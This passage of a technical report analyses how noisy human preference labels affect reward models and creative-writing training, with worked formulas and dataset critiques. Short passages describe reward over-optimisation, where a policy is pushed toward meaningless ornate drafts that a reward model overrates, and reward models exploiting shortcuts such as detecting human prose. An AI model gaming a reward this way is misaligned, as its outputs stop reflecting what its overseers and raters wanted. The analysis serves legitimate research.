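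On HelpSteer3, anchors from the model judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised RewardBench accuracy from 79.4 to 83.8 per cent. On MultiPref, the best anchor model gained more than 10 points on RewardBench but did worse than soft labels on PPE-P. The anchors came from language models and existing reward models, so they added new judgements as well as solving the mathematical problem. Without them, the variance-aware model did about as well as an ordinary one. A developer could get the anchors from people instead, perhaps by asking two yes-or-no questions about originality, but nobody has shown that this works. The standard deviation combines differences in taste with rating errors, so a developer couldn't tell from it whether a contested story divides careful readers or just confuses them.

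### Correcting the loss for wrong labels

A developer who knows the error rate can change the loss to allow for it. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan did this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The correction also works for reward models. If L is the loss with the label as given and L′ is the loss with the label reversed, the corrected loss is

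((1 − e) × L − e × L′) / (1 − 2e)

Take the earlier pair with a gap of 2 and an error rate of 0.35. With perfect labels the loss would be 0.13. The corrected loss is −2.21 when the label is right and 4.46 when it is wrong, and the average is

0.65 × (−2.21) + 0.35 × 4.46 = 0.13

so the bias has gone. The same numbers show the price of removing it. The result for any one pair is now very far from 0.13, and the developer has to average over many pairs before the correct value emerges. The correction also makes every update stronger, whether or not its label is right. As e approaches one half, the divisor approaches zero and the variation grows without limit.

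Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on film reviews. They had a small language model, GPT-2 Large, continue the openings of reviews, and used an automatic sentiment scorer to label which of two continuations was more positive. They then reversed 40 per cent of the labels. After 1,000 training steps, the average sentiment score was 0.99 with perfect labels, 0.88 with ordinary DPO on the noisy labels, and 0.99 with the corrected loss on the noisy labels. When they trained a reward model first and then used reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.99, 0.78 and 0.94, in the same order.

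These are good results under favourable conditions. The researchers reversed labels at random and had dropped pairs whose sentiment scores were close. Positive sentiment is also easy to learn, so even a small share of the 10,000 training pairs may have been enough. They also tried a dataset of human preferences without adding noise, assuming that 10 per cent of its labels were wrong. With Llama-2-7B, the corrected loss improved the win rate by 51 per cent over the starting model, compared with 46 per cent for ordinary DPO.

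The error rates in this section's tables are the wrong ones to put into the formula. They include ordinary mistakes on close pairs, which the Bradley-Terry loss already allows for. Suppose the reliability is 0.2 and two stories are two standard deviations apart, so that 76 per cent of raters choose the more original one. Correcting that share for a 35 per cent error rate gives

(0.76 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.70) = 1.37

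which is impossible for a probability, and training would keep widening the gap. The formula needs the rate of errors that have nothing to do with how close the stories are, such as misread instructions and random clicking. To estimate it, the developer could include some pairs in which one story is obviously more original and count how often raters get them wrong.

Assuming too much noise can also increase error. In simulations with no wrong labels, reported in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), methods that assumed some were wrong had relative errors of 0.250 to 0.722, compared with 0.162 for a method that didn't. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proposes losses that avoid this problem because they don't require an estimate of how often labels are wrong, though their protection still depends on the kind of noise.

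Systematic errors are harder to correct than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed labels according to response length to create a false preference for shorter responses. When at least 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, Dr.DPO, a method that models label noise, did worse than ordinary DPO. Raters who reward polish or length when asked to judge originality would also produce systematic errors.

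Pan and colleagues instead use a training method that can ignore labels when they conflict with those of similar texts. This avoids assuming a constant error rate, but it could suit originality poorly. Two stories with nearly the same content may differ in originality because of how they are told, and the method might discard the label that records the difference.

No correction can recover information that the labels don't contain. In the simulations of reliability weighting, the relative error of the proposed method, which was designed for noisy data, rose from 0.285 to 0.612 as the share of wrong labels went from 20 to 40 per cent. At 50 per cent, random errors leave nothing to learn from the labels. *PaTaRM* (2025) found that an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model fell to chance at that point, while a reward model that uses written rubrics remained much more accurate. That accuracy can't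 have come from the labels' rankings, so it presumably came from the underlying language model's earlier training. A developer who relied on this robustness for originality would be replacing the raters with a model judge.

### The ceiling that noisy test labels set

Wrong labels also affect a reward model's measured accuracy. A model that puts every pair in the order a very large panel would give still disagrees with every wrong label, so it scores only 1 − e when tested against one person's labels. That is 65 per cent if the raters have a reliability of 0.2, and 56 per cent if it is 0.036. A developer who expects a score near 100 per cent might reject an excellent model.

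If the model's mistakes are independent of the raters' mistakes, then

measured accuracy = e + (1 − 2e) × true accuracy

and the developer can solve for the true accuracy. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, uses a version of this for judgements with three possible answers. Its annotators agreed with one another 71.7 per cent of the time, which implies that each was right about 84 per cent of the time. The model agreed with them 60.3 per cent of the time, and the correction raised its estimated accuracy to 68.9 per cent.

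The correction can overstate a reward model's accuracy, because models and people both tend to make mistakes on close pairs. With a reliability of 0.2 and normally distributed errors, a model that is right on 80 per cent of pairs would have a measured accuracy of 62 per cent, which the correction would raise to 90 per cent. Noisy tests also shrink real differences between models. In this example, a perfect model would score 65 per cent, only 3 points higher. The developer would need about 900 test pairs for a difference that small to reach two standard errors. Using the average of ten raters' scores as the test label would raise the perfect model's score to 82 per cent and make the two models easier to tell apart.

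Some published accuracy ceilings make raters seem to agree more than they do. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs, had five designers judge each pair. It set its ceiling at 0.741, the average share of designers who voted with the majority, and treats accuracy above 0.78 as suspect. But each designer's own vote helps decide the majority, which inflates that share. Five designers choosing at random would average 0.69, so 0.741 is only about 0.05 above chance.

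*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this circularity by splitting the annotators into two groups and using one group's labels to set the ceiling and the other's as the test labels. The paper treats a model score clearly above the ceiling as a sign of an error, such as test labels leaking into training, rather than as evidence that the model is better than people.

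On originality ratings, a reward model can also exceed the ceiling by learning the taste of the person who labels the test pairs. Suppose item value accounts for 20 per cent of the variance and one rater's stable taste for another 30, and that rater labels both the training pairs and the test pairs. A reward model that learned the rater's taste perfectly could score 75 per cent, while one that matched a very large panel would score 65. The developer would pick the wrong model, so different people should label the training and test pairs.

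## What reward models trained on creative-writing preferences have learned

If preference labels for creative writing were mostly noise, a reward model trained on them would do little better than chance on new pairs. Three datasets allow this check, though none has labels that measure originality alone. LitBench (Fein and colleagues) uses votes by Reddit readers, so its labels measure popularity. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, which uses annotators' grades for overall quality and reserves the top grade for original work. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a test called StoryRMB, whose labels measure overall story quality, and reward models called StoryReward.

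| Test | What the label means | Items | Chance (%) | Best existing model (%) | Best model trained for the task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | Popularity on Reddit | 2,480 pairs | 50 | 73 | 78 |
| WritingPreferenceBench, English | Overall quality, with originality needed for the top grade | 1,200 pairs | 50 | 82 | None trained |
| StoryRMB | Overall quality | 1,133 sets of four stories | 25 | 66 | 75 |

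All three tests contain a signal that a model can predict. How much of it concerns originality is harder to say.

### Votes from Reddit readers

Fein and colleagues trained their reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from before 2023 and tested them on later pairs. Their best Bradley-Terry model, which gives each story a number, and a generative reward model, which writes its verdict as text, both agreed with the votes on 78 per cent of test pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of ten model judges without this training, at 73 per cent.

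The five-point gap is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the trained models were trained on thousands of examples of what Reddit readers like, while the judges had only a prompt. The trained models may predict that audience's preferences better without being better judges of writing in general.

The researchers also read 50 of the pairs. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, such as a tyrant queen who defeats her opponents with absurd politeness. Losing stories were often dry or confusing, and one science-fiction tale had too many characters to follow. Voters therefore seem to prefer surprising stories, at least when they are easy to follow, and a stranger story that takes more effort to read might well lose.

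Some of the test labels are probably wrong even as measures of popularity. Each story needed at least 10 votes, and the gap had to be at least 25 per cent of the winner's total, so a pair with 14 and 10 votes qualifies, as does one with 140 and 100. If people vote independently, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the pair's combined votes, or 4.9 votes for the smaller pair and 15.5 for the larger. The chance that the same story would still lead after many more votes is about 79 per cent for the smaller pair and over 99 per cent for the larger. Many losing stories had close to 10 votes, so 78 per cent may be closer to the highest achievable accuracy than it looks.

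Two other filters dealt with consistent biases. A story posted early has longer to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which the later story had more votes. They also balanced the lengths of winning and losing stories. To test these choices, they trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on larger sets with less filtering. Its accuracy levelled off at 65 per cent with 395,000 pairs and no timing rule, and at 70 per cent with 1.03 million pairs and the timing rule but no length balancing. The same model was more accurate when trained on the much smaller filtered set.

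So 9 or 23 times as many pairs did not make up for the biases, which is expected if extra labels cancel only independent errors. However, the test pairs had been through the same filters, so a model that had learned to favour long stories could not benefit from that preference on the test, although it might have predicted ordinary Reddit votes quite well. The researchers also used vote differences to select the pairs in both larger sets, so the experiment doesn't show whether dropping close pairs helps.

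### Annotators' grades

WritingPreferenceBench is closer to a test of originality. Ying and colleagues had 20 language models write five responses to each prompt, in 51 categories from poems to meeting minutes. They removed the roughly 15 per cent of responses that had serious errors. Annotators with eight hours of training then graded the rest from 0 to 3. A text that is well structured but predictable gets a 2, while a 3 requires creativity, a fluent style and publishable quality. In the English pairs, the preferred texts averaged 2.91 and the others 1.60.

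Ying and colleagues' final set has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts. Four existing scalar reward models, which give each text a single number, averaged 52.7 per cent accuracy across the two languages. Ying and colleagues describe this average as indistinguishable from chance and conclude that current reward models mainly learn to detect objective errors.

The four reward models' low average score can't show that the labels are unlearnable, because the researchers did not train any of the models on those labels. Nvidia designed one of the four, AceMath-7B, for mathematics. Another, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6 per cent in English, nearly nine standard errors above chance.

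The published results also seem to contain a mistake. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English accuracies in seven of the eight genres, including 21.7 per cent on scripts, and the same average of 46.8. They differ only on functional documents, at 48.0 and 49.0. Two models with such different sizes and purposes are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Neither model's English result can be trusted, though leaving out both rows raises the scalar average only to 54.7 per cent.

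Ying and colleagues contrast the scalar average with 81.8 per cent accuracy for generative reward models that reason before they choose. That figure is one model's English result, from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The other two models scored 56.8 and 62.5 per cent in English. All three together averaged 67 per cent in English and 62 per cent in Chinese. Reasoning does not convincingly explain the best result, because the model that scored 56.8 per cent is the same size and also reasons first. In the LitBench experiments, training a generative model to reason before its verdict lowered its accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent.

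Given the 81.8 per cent agreement, probably no more than about 18 per cent of the English labels are wrong, unless the model makes the same mistakes as the annotators. Both could, for example, favour longer texts. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the others 840. The medians were closer, at 962 and 792. If the lengths in a pair are independent and follow a log-normal distribution, always choosing the longer text would match the label about 57 per cent of the time, which is better than the scalar average but far below 81.8 per cent.

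Newer model judges still make many errors on this test. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and several other models on 263 of the pairs, showing each pair in both orders. Accuracy ranged from 51 to 64 per cent and averaged 58. Reversing the order of the two texts changed the verdict on 10.6 per cent of pairs for Kimi-K2.6 and on 78.7 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

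When a judge changes its verdict on a pair, the pair counts as half right, which pulls the judge's accuracy toward 50 per cent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 62 per cent of pairs and was 58.4 per cent accurate overall, so it must have been right on about 72 per cent of the pairs where its verdict was stable. Some of these judges may therefore be better at comparing the texts than their overall accuracy suggests.

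### Labels that language models helped to make

In StoryRMB, a reward model picks the best of four stories. GPT-4o, the best existing model, was right on 66.3 per cent of the sets, and StoryReward-Qwen, which was trained on story preferences, on 75.0 per cent. These accuracies aren't directly comparable with accuracy on pairs, because guessing is right 25 per cent of the time with four stories and 50 per cent with two. If the models' ratings of stories follow bell curves, the equivalent accuracies on pairs are about 83 and 88 per cent. The version of StoryReward built on Llama reached only 61.4 per cent, so training did not always beat the best existing model.

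Xia and colleagues decided which story was best in three different ways:

| How they chose the best story | Sets | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| They assumed that the human-written story was best, and annotators checked | 509 | 45 |
| Four language models ranked the stories, and annotators checked | 394 | 35 |
| The models disagreed strongly, and people ranked the stories | 230 | 20 |

The models' scores influenced the middle group most. Four language models scored each machine-written story, and the researchers compared the resulting rankings. If the models agreed on roughly 80 per cent or more of the orderings, the researchers averaged the scores to produce one ranking. Annotators then checked whether the higher-ranked stories were better. When an annotator couldn't decide, the researchers kept the models' ranking.

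This saved about 30 per cent of the annotators' time, but it also gave them an answer to accept. They may have agreed with rankings they would not have produced themselves, and in the closest cases the models' rankings stood by default. Annotators who checked the human-written stories also knew which answer the researchers expected. They marked 91 of the original 600 sets as unsure, and the researchers dropped those sets.

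A separate scoring method based on a language model picked the labelled story in 94 per cent of sets that contained only machine-written stories, but in 54 per cent of sets that included a human one. Circular labels may explain part of the 94 per cent, because models ranked 394 of the machine-only sets. But even if the method was right on all of those, it must also have been right on at least about 84 per cent of the 230 sets that people ranked. Another possible reason is that each set contained one story from each of four different language models, so a judge that recognised the strongest model's style could do well without comparing the stories closely.

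Several existing reward models did worse than guessing on this test, and one scored 14.9 per cent, so they must have consistently preferred stories that the labels ranked lower. Xia and colleagues found that existing models did much worse when the right answer was the human story. A reward model can therefore raise its score considerably by learning to recognise human writing.

In about 30,000 of the roughly 94,000 pairs in StoryReward's training data, the text labeled better is a human story and the other is a language model's rewrite of it. In another 10,000, language models wrote both texts, but only the preferred one drew on a human story. These labels assume that the human story, or the text that drew on one, is better, and the researchers checked each assumption on just 20 examples. Most of the remaining labels come from larger language models, which either judged the stories or wrote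 the one labeled better.

Only about 6,000 of StoryReward's training pairs use readers' behaviour directly, through readership counts on the Chinese site Douban. Replacing these with pairs in which the larger model's story counted as better lowered accuracy only from 75.0 to 73.9 per cent, which could be chance. StoryReward's success is weak evidence that human ratings are reliable enough for training, because very little of its training depended on them.

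StoryReward also scored 78.8 per cent on the "creativity" subset, compared with 63.7 per cent for GPT-4o. This subset consists of the 292 sets in which creativity most clearly separated the best story from the others, according to scores from language models. The right answer is still the best story overall, so the result doesn't show that StoryReward can rank stories by creativity.

### Shortcuts to the right answer

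A reward model can predict preferences from features that readers don't care about. When Xia and colleagues first used original human continuations as the preferred texts, the trained model scored below 30 per cent on StoryRMB. They suspect it had learned superficial differences between human and machine prose, so they switched to machine-written texts based on human ones.

The final model may still rely on one such difference. The researchers measured how often a story mixes ordinary sentences with extremely short or long ones, a pattern they associate with human writing. The measure was about 12 per cent higher for StoryReward-Qwen's choices than for the stories labelled "best". If the pattern sometimes misled the model, the measure should be higher for its wrong choices than for its right ones, and it was, but only slightly.

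Generative reward models output reasons for their verdicts, which allows a more direct check of what they have learned. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of the annotators' reasons a model's output matched. They trained one model on general preference data and rewarded it only for correct verdicts. On creative writing, the share of annotators' reasons it matched fell from 24 to 17 per cent. When they also rewarded it for matching those reasons, the share was 25 per cent.

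Training on verdicts alone also raised the proportion of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other, from 18 to 62 per cent. A model's stated reasons may not be what led to its verdict, so this doesn't prove that it judged the texts differently. But a developer who wants to reward originality can't assume that a model's accurate verdicts are based on what the raters found original.

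### What filtering keeps

All these datasets leave out some pairs or sets that are hard to label. A common rule keeps a pair if at least two of three annotators prefer the same text. But if every annotator has to choose A or B, at least two will always agree, even if all three choose at random, so the rule removes nothing.

Requiring at least two of three annotators to prefer the same text excludes pairs only if annotators can call a tie, which they can do in WritingPreferenceBench by giving both texts the same grade. If three annotators graded at random and tied 10 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of pairs would still pass. If they used four grades equally often, they would tie 25 per cent of the time, and 63 per cent of pairs would pass.

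Requiring all three annotators to agree is much stricter, because annotators choosing at random, with no ties allowed, would all agree on only 25 per cent of pairs. Wang and colleagues removed every pair on which their annotators disagreed, which left 207 of 350 creative-writing pairs. If there were no ties and every disagreement was about which text was better, two annotators agreed on about 73 per cent of pairs on average. By the formula from the previous section, this implies a single-rater reliability of about 0.65 for overall preference.

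WritingPreferenceBench also required a gap of at least one grade, which probably removed more doubtful pairs than the two-of-three rule did. In an invented example of such a filter, three raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.2 score both stories in each pair, and the developer keeps the one-third of pairs whose average scores differ most. The developer then tests a reward model whose scores correlate at 0.6 with those of a very large panel.

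| Pairs | Labels correct (%) | Model agrees with the labels (%) | Model agrees with a very large panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 73 | 63 | 70 |
| The third with the widest gaps | 89 | 74 | 76 |
| The other two-thirds | 65 | 58 | 68 |

Filtering raises the model's measured accuracy from 63 to 74 per cent without changing the model. Part of the increase is legitimate, because the better labels mark fewer correct choices as mistakes. The rest comes from easier pairs. The same model would be right 86 per cent of the time when two stories are two standard deviations apart, but only 55 per cent when they are a quarter of a standard deviation apart, so a test made up mostly of wide gaps gives very little information about its accuracy on the closest pairs.

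By the earlier formula for the value of noisy labels, 10,000 pairs labelled in this way are worth about 2,060 perfect labels, and the widest third alone is worth about 2,010. Discarding the other pairs therefore slightly reduces the value of the training data. Those pairs are worth about 570 perfect labels by themselves, so it is probably best to keep them but give them less weight. This calculation assumes random errors. Filters that remove a consistent bias, as the timing and length rules did for Reddit, can help far more.

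A filter based on average scores can also remove the most divisive stories. Suppose three annotators grade one story 3, 3 and 0 for creativity and another 2, 2 and 2. Both stories average 2, so the filter drops the pair, even though two annotators gave the first story the top grade.

### New machine-written stories

The LitBench and StoryReward models have also been tested on new stories, written by two language models for LitBench and by one for StoryReward. In the LitBench test, 46 crowd-workers in the United States and Britain compared the reward model's highest-scoring story with its lowest-scoring one, with 10 to 13 workers judging each pair. They chose the highest-scoring story 57 per cent of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had agreed with 73 per cent of the Reddit labels, did no better than chance.

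The result supports Fein and colleagues' conclusion that training on Reddit votes carries over to new machine-written stories, but the effect is weak. The best and worst of 64 stories should be about 4.7 standard deviations apart in reward, a very large gap. Even if one crowd-worker's reliability were only 0.10, like that of one student in the earlier study of short fiction, crowd-workers would choose the reward model's top story about 87 per cent of the time if the model matched a very large panel perfectly. At that reliability, the observed result, leaving out the 2 per cent without a choice, implies a correlation of only about 0.2 between the rewards and the panel's opinion. If the crowd-workers were more reliable, the correlation would be even lower.

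Xia and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts. Two annotators ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. When StoryReward and another reward model each picked a story, StoryReward's pick ranked lower in fewer than 30 per cent of cases. This result is encouraging, but it depends partly on how weak the other reward models were and doesn't show how close StoryReward's picks came to the top of the ranking.

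StoryReward also did worse on the StoryRMB sets in which language models wrote all four stories. Xia and colleagues suggest that it still struggles to identify the best of several good, similar machine-written stories. A developer collecting originality labels would face many comparisons like these. The researchers did not ask people in either trial which story was more original.

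## What noisy originality rewards do to the trained model

Errors in the labels affect the result whether a developer uses the reward model to choose between new stories or to train the language model that writes them. Some errors mainly weaken the training, while others steadily push the language model in a direction the developer did not intend.

### Random error and shared error

Random errors are independent, so one rater's mistakes don't predict another's. A shared error is one that many raters tend to make, such as choosing the more ornate story when asked which is more original.

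Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out how a shared tendency passes through training. They propose that stressful working conditions could shift raters' preferences, and they illustrate this with invented numbers, not data. The arithmetic works for any shared tendency, though. Suppose two stories are equally original, and a fifth of the labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points too likely to choose the ornate one. The share of labels that favour it is then

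0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53

and the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the ornate story's reward is 0.12 higher. With 1,000 labels on similar pairs, random variation could easily hide a shift of 3 points. With 100,000 labels, the reward model would learn it quite precisely. Collecting more labels of the same kind therefore reduces random error but leaves the shared error in place.

Reinforcement learning then acts on that gap. With a fixed reward model, the ideal result is

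new probability of a response ∝ original probability × exp(reward / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. A reward gap of g multiplies the odds of the better-scoring response by exp(g / λ).

When 35 per cent of labels are wrong at random, a true reward gap of 2 between two stories shrinks to 0.47. With λ at 0.5, the formula then multiplies the odds of the better story by 2.6 instead of 55, so the language model barely changes. The developer can restore most of the effect by lowering λ to 0.12, but this also strengthens the shared error. The reward advantage of 0.12 for ornate prose then multiplies the odds of an ornate story by 2.7 instead of 1.3.

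Hiring many raters from one place helps less than hiring the same number of independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are equivalent to about 48 independent raters.

### Choosing the best of 16 stories

Suppose a language model writes 16 stories for a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the reward also correlates at r with a very large panel's judgement of originality, and the two together follow a joint bell curve, the average gain in originality is

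r × 1.77

standard deviations. The correlation has to hold among stories for the same prompt.

| Correlation with the panel (r) | Random pairs in the right order (%) | Gain from the best of 16 (SD) | Chosen story less original than average (%) | Gain from the best of 1,000 (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 0.53 | 29 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 0.88 | 16 | 1.62 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 1.41 | 2 | 2.59 |

At r = 0.3, selection still helps on average, but the chosen story is less original than the model's typical story for that prompt nearly 30% of the time. Compensating for this takes many more drafts. The best of 1,000 at r = 0.3 gains about as much as the best of five or six at r = 0.8.

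The r in this formula describes the reward model. It can be much higher than the correlation between two raters, because a reward model can average over thousands of noisy labels, but it can also be low. When crowd-workers chose between LitBench's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring new stories, their choices implied an r of only about 0.2 for overall preference, which would give a gain of 0.35.

Strong optimisation can do worse than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that the reward tracks originality equally well among extreme and ordinary stories. Suppose one draft in 100 is full of grand but meaningless phrases, and the reward model overrates such drafts by five standard deviations. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts will be one of these about 15 per cent of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 nearly always will be. Reinforcement learning also trains the language model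 to write such drafts more often.

Training can also raise the reward further than selection does. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the formula for the ideal result gives an average reward 1/λ higher than the original model's. A λ of 0.57 matches the best of 16, while a λ of 0.2 raises the average by five standard deviations, a level that fewer than one in a million of the original model's stories would reach. The labels contain almost no information about such stories. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite simulations by Gao and colleagues in which the reward used for training kept rising after the score from a larger "gold" reward model had begun to fall. A developer can check for this by having people compare stories from several stages of training.

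### Qualities that raters agree on

When raters choose the better story overall, the reward model learns more about the qualities they agree on. In the study by Singh and colleagues, the reliability of one volunteer's scores was about 0.232 for craft and 0.036 for originality. Imagine that raters like these form an impression of each quality and give the two equal weight. Over many raters, individual tastes and errors cancel, leaving an average preference of

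√0.232 × craft + √0.036 × originality = 0.48 × craft + 0.19 × originality

with both qualities measured in standard deviations of a very large panel's judgement. The weight on originality is about 0.4 of the weight on craft, although every rater valued them equally.

This example is only illustrative. It treats the published alphas as reliabilities and assumes that the two impressions vary equally within each rater's scores, that errors about craft and originality are independent, and that the reward model learns the average preference perfectly.

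If craft and originality are uncorrelated, choosing the best of 16 stories by this reward raises craft by 1.64 standard deviations and originality by 0.65. Equal weights would raise both by 1.25. If the correlation is −0.5, the stories chosen by this reward would be about 0.2 standard deviations less original than average, so the developer would be training the model to be less original even though all the raters wanted originality.

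How much this matters depends on why agreement on originality was low. If the stories differed little in originality, a point of originality still earns as much reward as a point of craft, and a language model that began to write much stranger stories would be rewarded for it. If the raters had different ideas of originality, their preferences cancel out and leave little shared judgement to reward.

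Asking raters about originality directly keeps craft from competing with it in the rating, as long as good writing doesn't influence their answers. A developer could also train separate reward models for originality and craft, put their scores on the same scale and add them with equal weight. This restores the weight on originality but also gives errors in the originality scores more influence.

### The preference for typical text

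Familiarity may be one of the qualities that raters agree on. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people systematically prefer typical text because it is easier to process, and that this makes trained language models repeat themselves. They model the reward as

reward = true usefulness + α × log(probability of the text) + noise

The probability comes from a base model, which is a language model that has not yet been trained on human preferences. A positive α means raters prefer the more predictable of two equally useful texts.

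To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. Both responses in a pair had the same correctness rating. They measured how probable each response was under two base models and estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the other.

Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal result gives

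new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / λ), where γ = 1 + α / λ

Suppose a model has three equally useful ideas for a story and chooses them 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time. With γ = 3, the shares become 78, 17 and 5 per cent. This happens even if the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly, so more labels don't prevent it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about larger preference datasets.

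The estimate of α is good evidence that these raters preferred predictable responses, but it doesn't show how much diversity the preference removes. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, so the estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in the formula. Responses matched on correctness also still differ in other ways. For example, a predictable answer may be better organised, and a rater who finds it more helpful for that reason isn't making a mistake.

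The raters were also judging helpfulness. People asked about originality might instead reward improbable text, which would make α negative and spread the model's choices more evenly. If α were below −λ, γ would be negative and the formula would favour the least probable text, which is mostly gibberish, unless the raters also marked down incoherent writing. A developer can check the sign of α by estimating it from a few thousand originality labels before training on them.

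Models also write similar stories for reasons other than raters' taste for the familiar. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Fixed chat templates can also reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are more varied than their target on some datasets, so repetition isn't inevitable.

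Zhang and colleagues found that models keep much of their variety after training. Asking a model for several responses and the probability of each made its creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. This could also help with labelling, because raters agree more when the stories they rate differ more.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers can also reverse some training labels on purpose and measure the effect on the language model. In the film-review experiment by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, reversing 40 per cent of the labels lowered the sentiment score about twice as much when training used a separate reward model as when it used DPO, though this was one small experiment on an easy task.

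More recently, Pan and colleagues reversed labels in the training data but left the test labels unchanged. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, the reward model explained 77% of the variance in the test labels with their noise-resistant method, up from 64% without it. They then used reinforcement learning to train two language models with each kind of reward model, and a model judge scored the responses for safety.

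| Language model | Safety test | Ordinary reward model | Noise-resistant reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 0.727 | 0.745 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FFT | 0.217 | 0.268 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAN | 0.658 | 0.684 |
| LLaMA2-7B | HarmBench | 0.953 | 0.965 |
| LLaMA2-7B | FFT | 0.784 | 0.820 |
| LLaMA2-7B | DAN | 0.782 | 0.795 |

All six scores improved, but only by 0.01 to 0.05, so a clearly better reward model changed the language models' behaviour fairly little. Because the comparison doesn't include a language model trained on the original labels, it measures the benefit of handling the noise but not the full harm the noise causes.

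*PLC-DPO* (2026) tests noise rates of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) tests 10 and 20 per cent. *PLC-DPO* and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) both give every training method the same swapped pairs, so differences in the results can't come from different errors. These designs are sound, but the rates are low for originality, where single-rater reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.036 imply that about 35 and 44 per cent of labels are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, suggests a lower range too, with 5 to 20 per cent covering most real annotation noise.

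Random swaps also imitate careless raters better than raters who share a bias. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) comes closer to a shared bias by making errors depend on the features of each pair. It uses a small model with random settings to give every pair a probability of being reversed, then reverses the pairs whose probability is above a threshold. Similar pairs therefore tend to have similar errors, as they would if raters shared a bias. But this bias is arbitrary, while a human preference for polish or familiar ideas would favour text that language models already write easily. The human bias could therefore damage originality more than an arbitrary one of the same size.

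*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) adds errors to a different kind of label, which records which of two preferences is stronger, by reversing 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the labels. A developer who asks raters how much more original one story is than another would need the same kind of test, since people may agree on which story is more original without agreeing on how much more original it is.

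### Reinforcement learning from screenwriters' choices

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write stories with a method they call RLCS, which uses a reward model based partly on expert choices. Professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model, judged the same pairs in both orders and wrote out its reasoning. The reward model was trained first on about 1,400 pairs on which Gemini agreed with the screenwriters both times, then by reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs and on others where several language models agreed.

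The first stage could therefore teach only the preferences that Gemini shared with the screenwriters. It is also unclear how much of the training relied on human labels. The main text describes the screenwriters' labels, but an appendix says that the preference data came from language model annotations and then also mentions human judgements.

The researchers tested their generative reward model on 500 other pairs labelled by screenwriters, and it agreed with 68.3 per cent of the labels. Claude-4-Sonnet agreed with 62.0 per cent, Gemini-2.5-Pro with 60.0 per cent, and a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size as the generative one with 54.1 per cent. The Bradley-Terry result is less than two standard errors above chance. The small amount of data may be one reason. If one screenwriter's reliability is about 0.55, like that of a single expert judging short fiction, 4,000 labels are worth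 roughly 1,100 perfect ones.

If the labels were correct and the pairs random, accuracies of 68.3 and 54.1 per cent would correspond to correlations of about 0.54 and 0.13. Picking the best of 16 outputs would then gain 0.96 and 0.23 standard deviations. Neither condition holds exactly. Wrong test labels would make both reward models look worse than they are, but the test pairs deliberately differed in qualities such as dialogue, pacing and coherence, which probably made them easier to judge.

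Li and colleagues then used the generative reward model to train a 72-billion-parameter language model, and people compared its stories with those of other systems on 300 new prompts.

| Compared with | RLCS preferred (%) | Tie (%) | Other system preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4 | 10.1 | 17.5 |
| Standard reinforcement learning with the Bradley-Terry reward | 66.8 | 12.3 | 20.9 |
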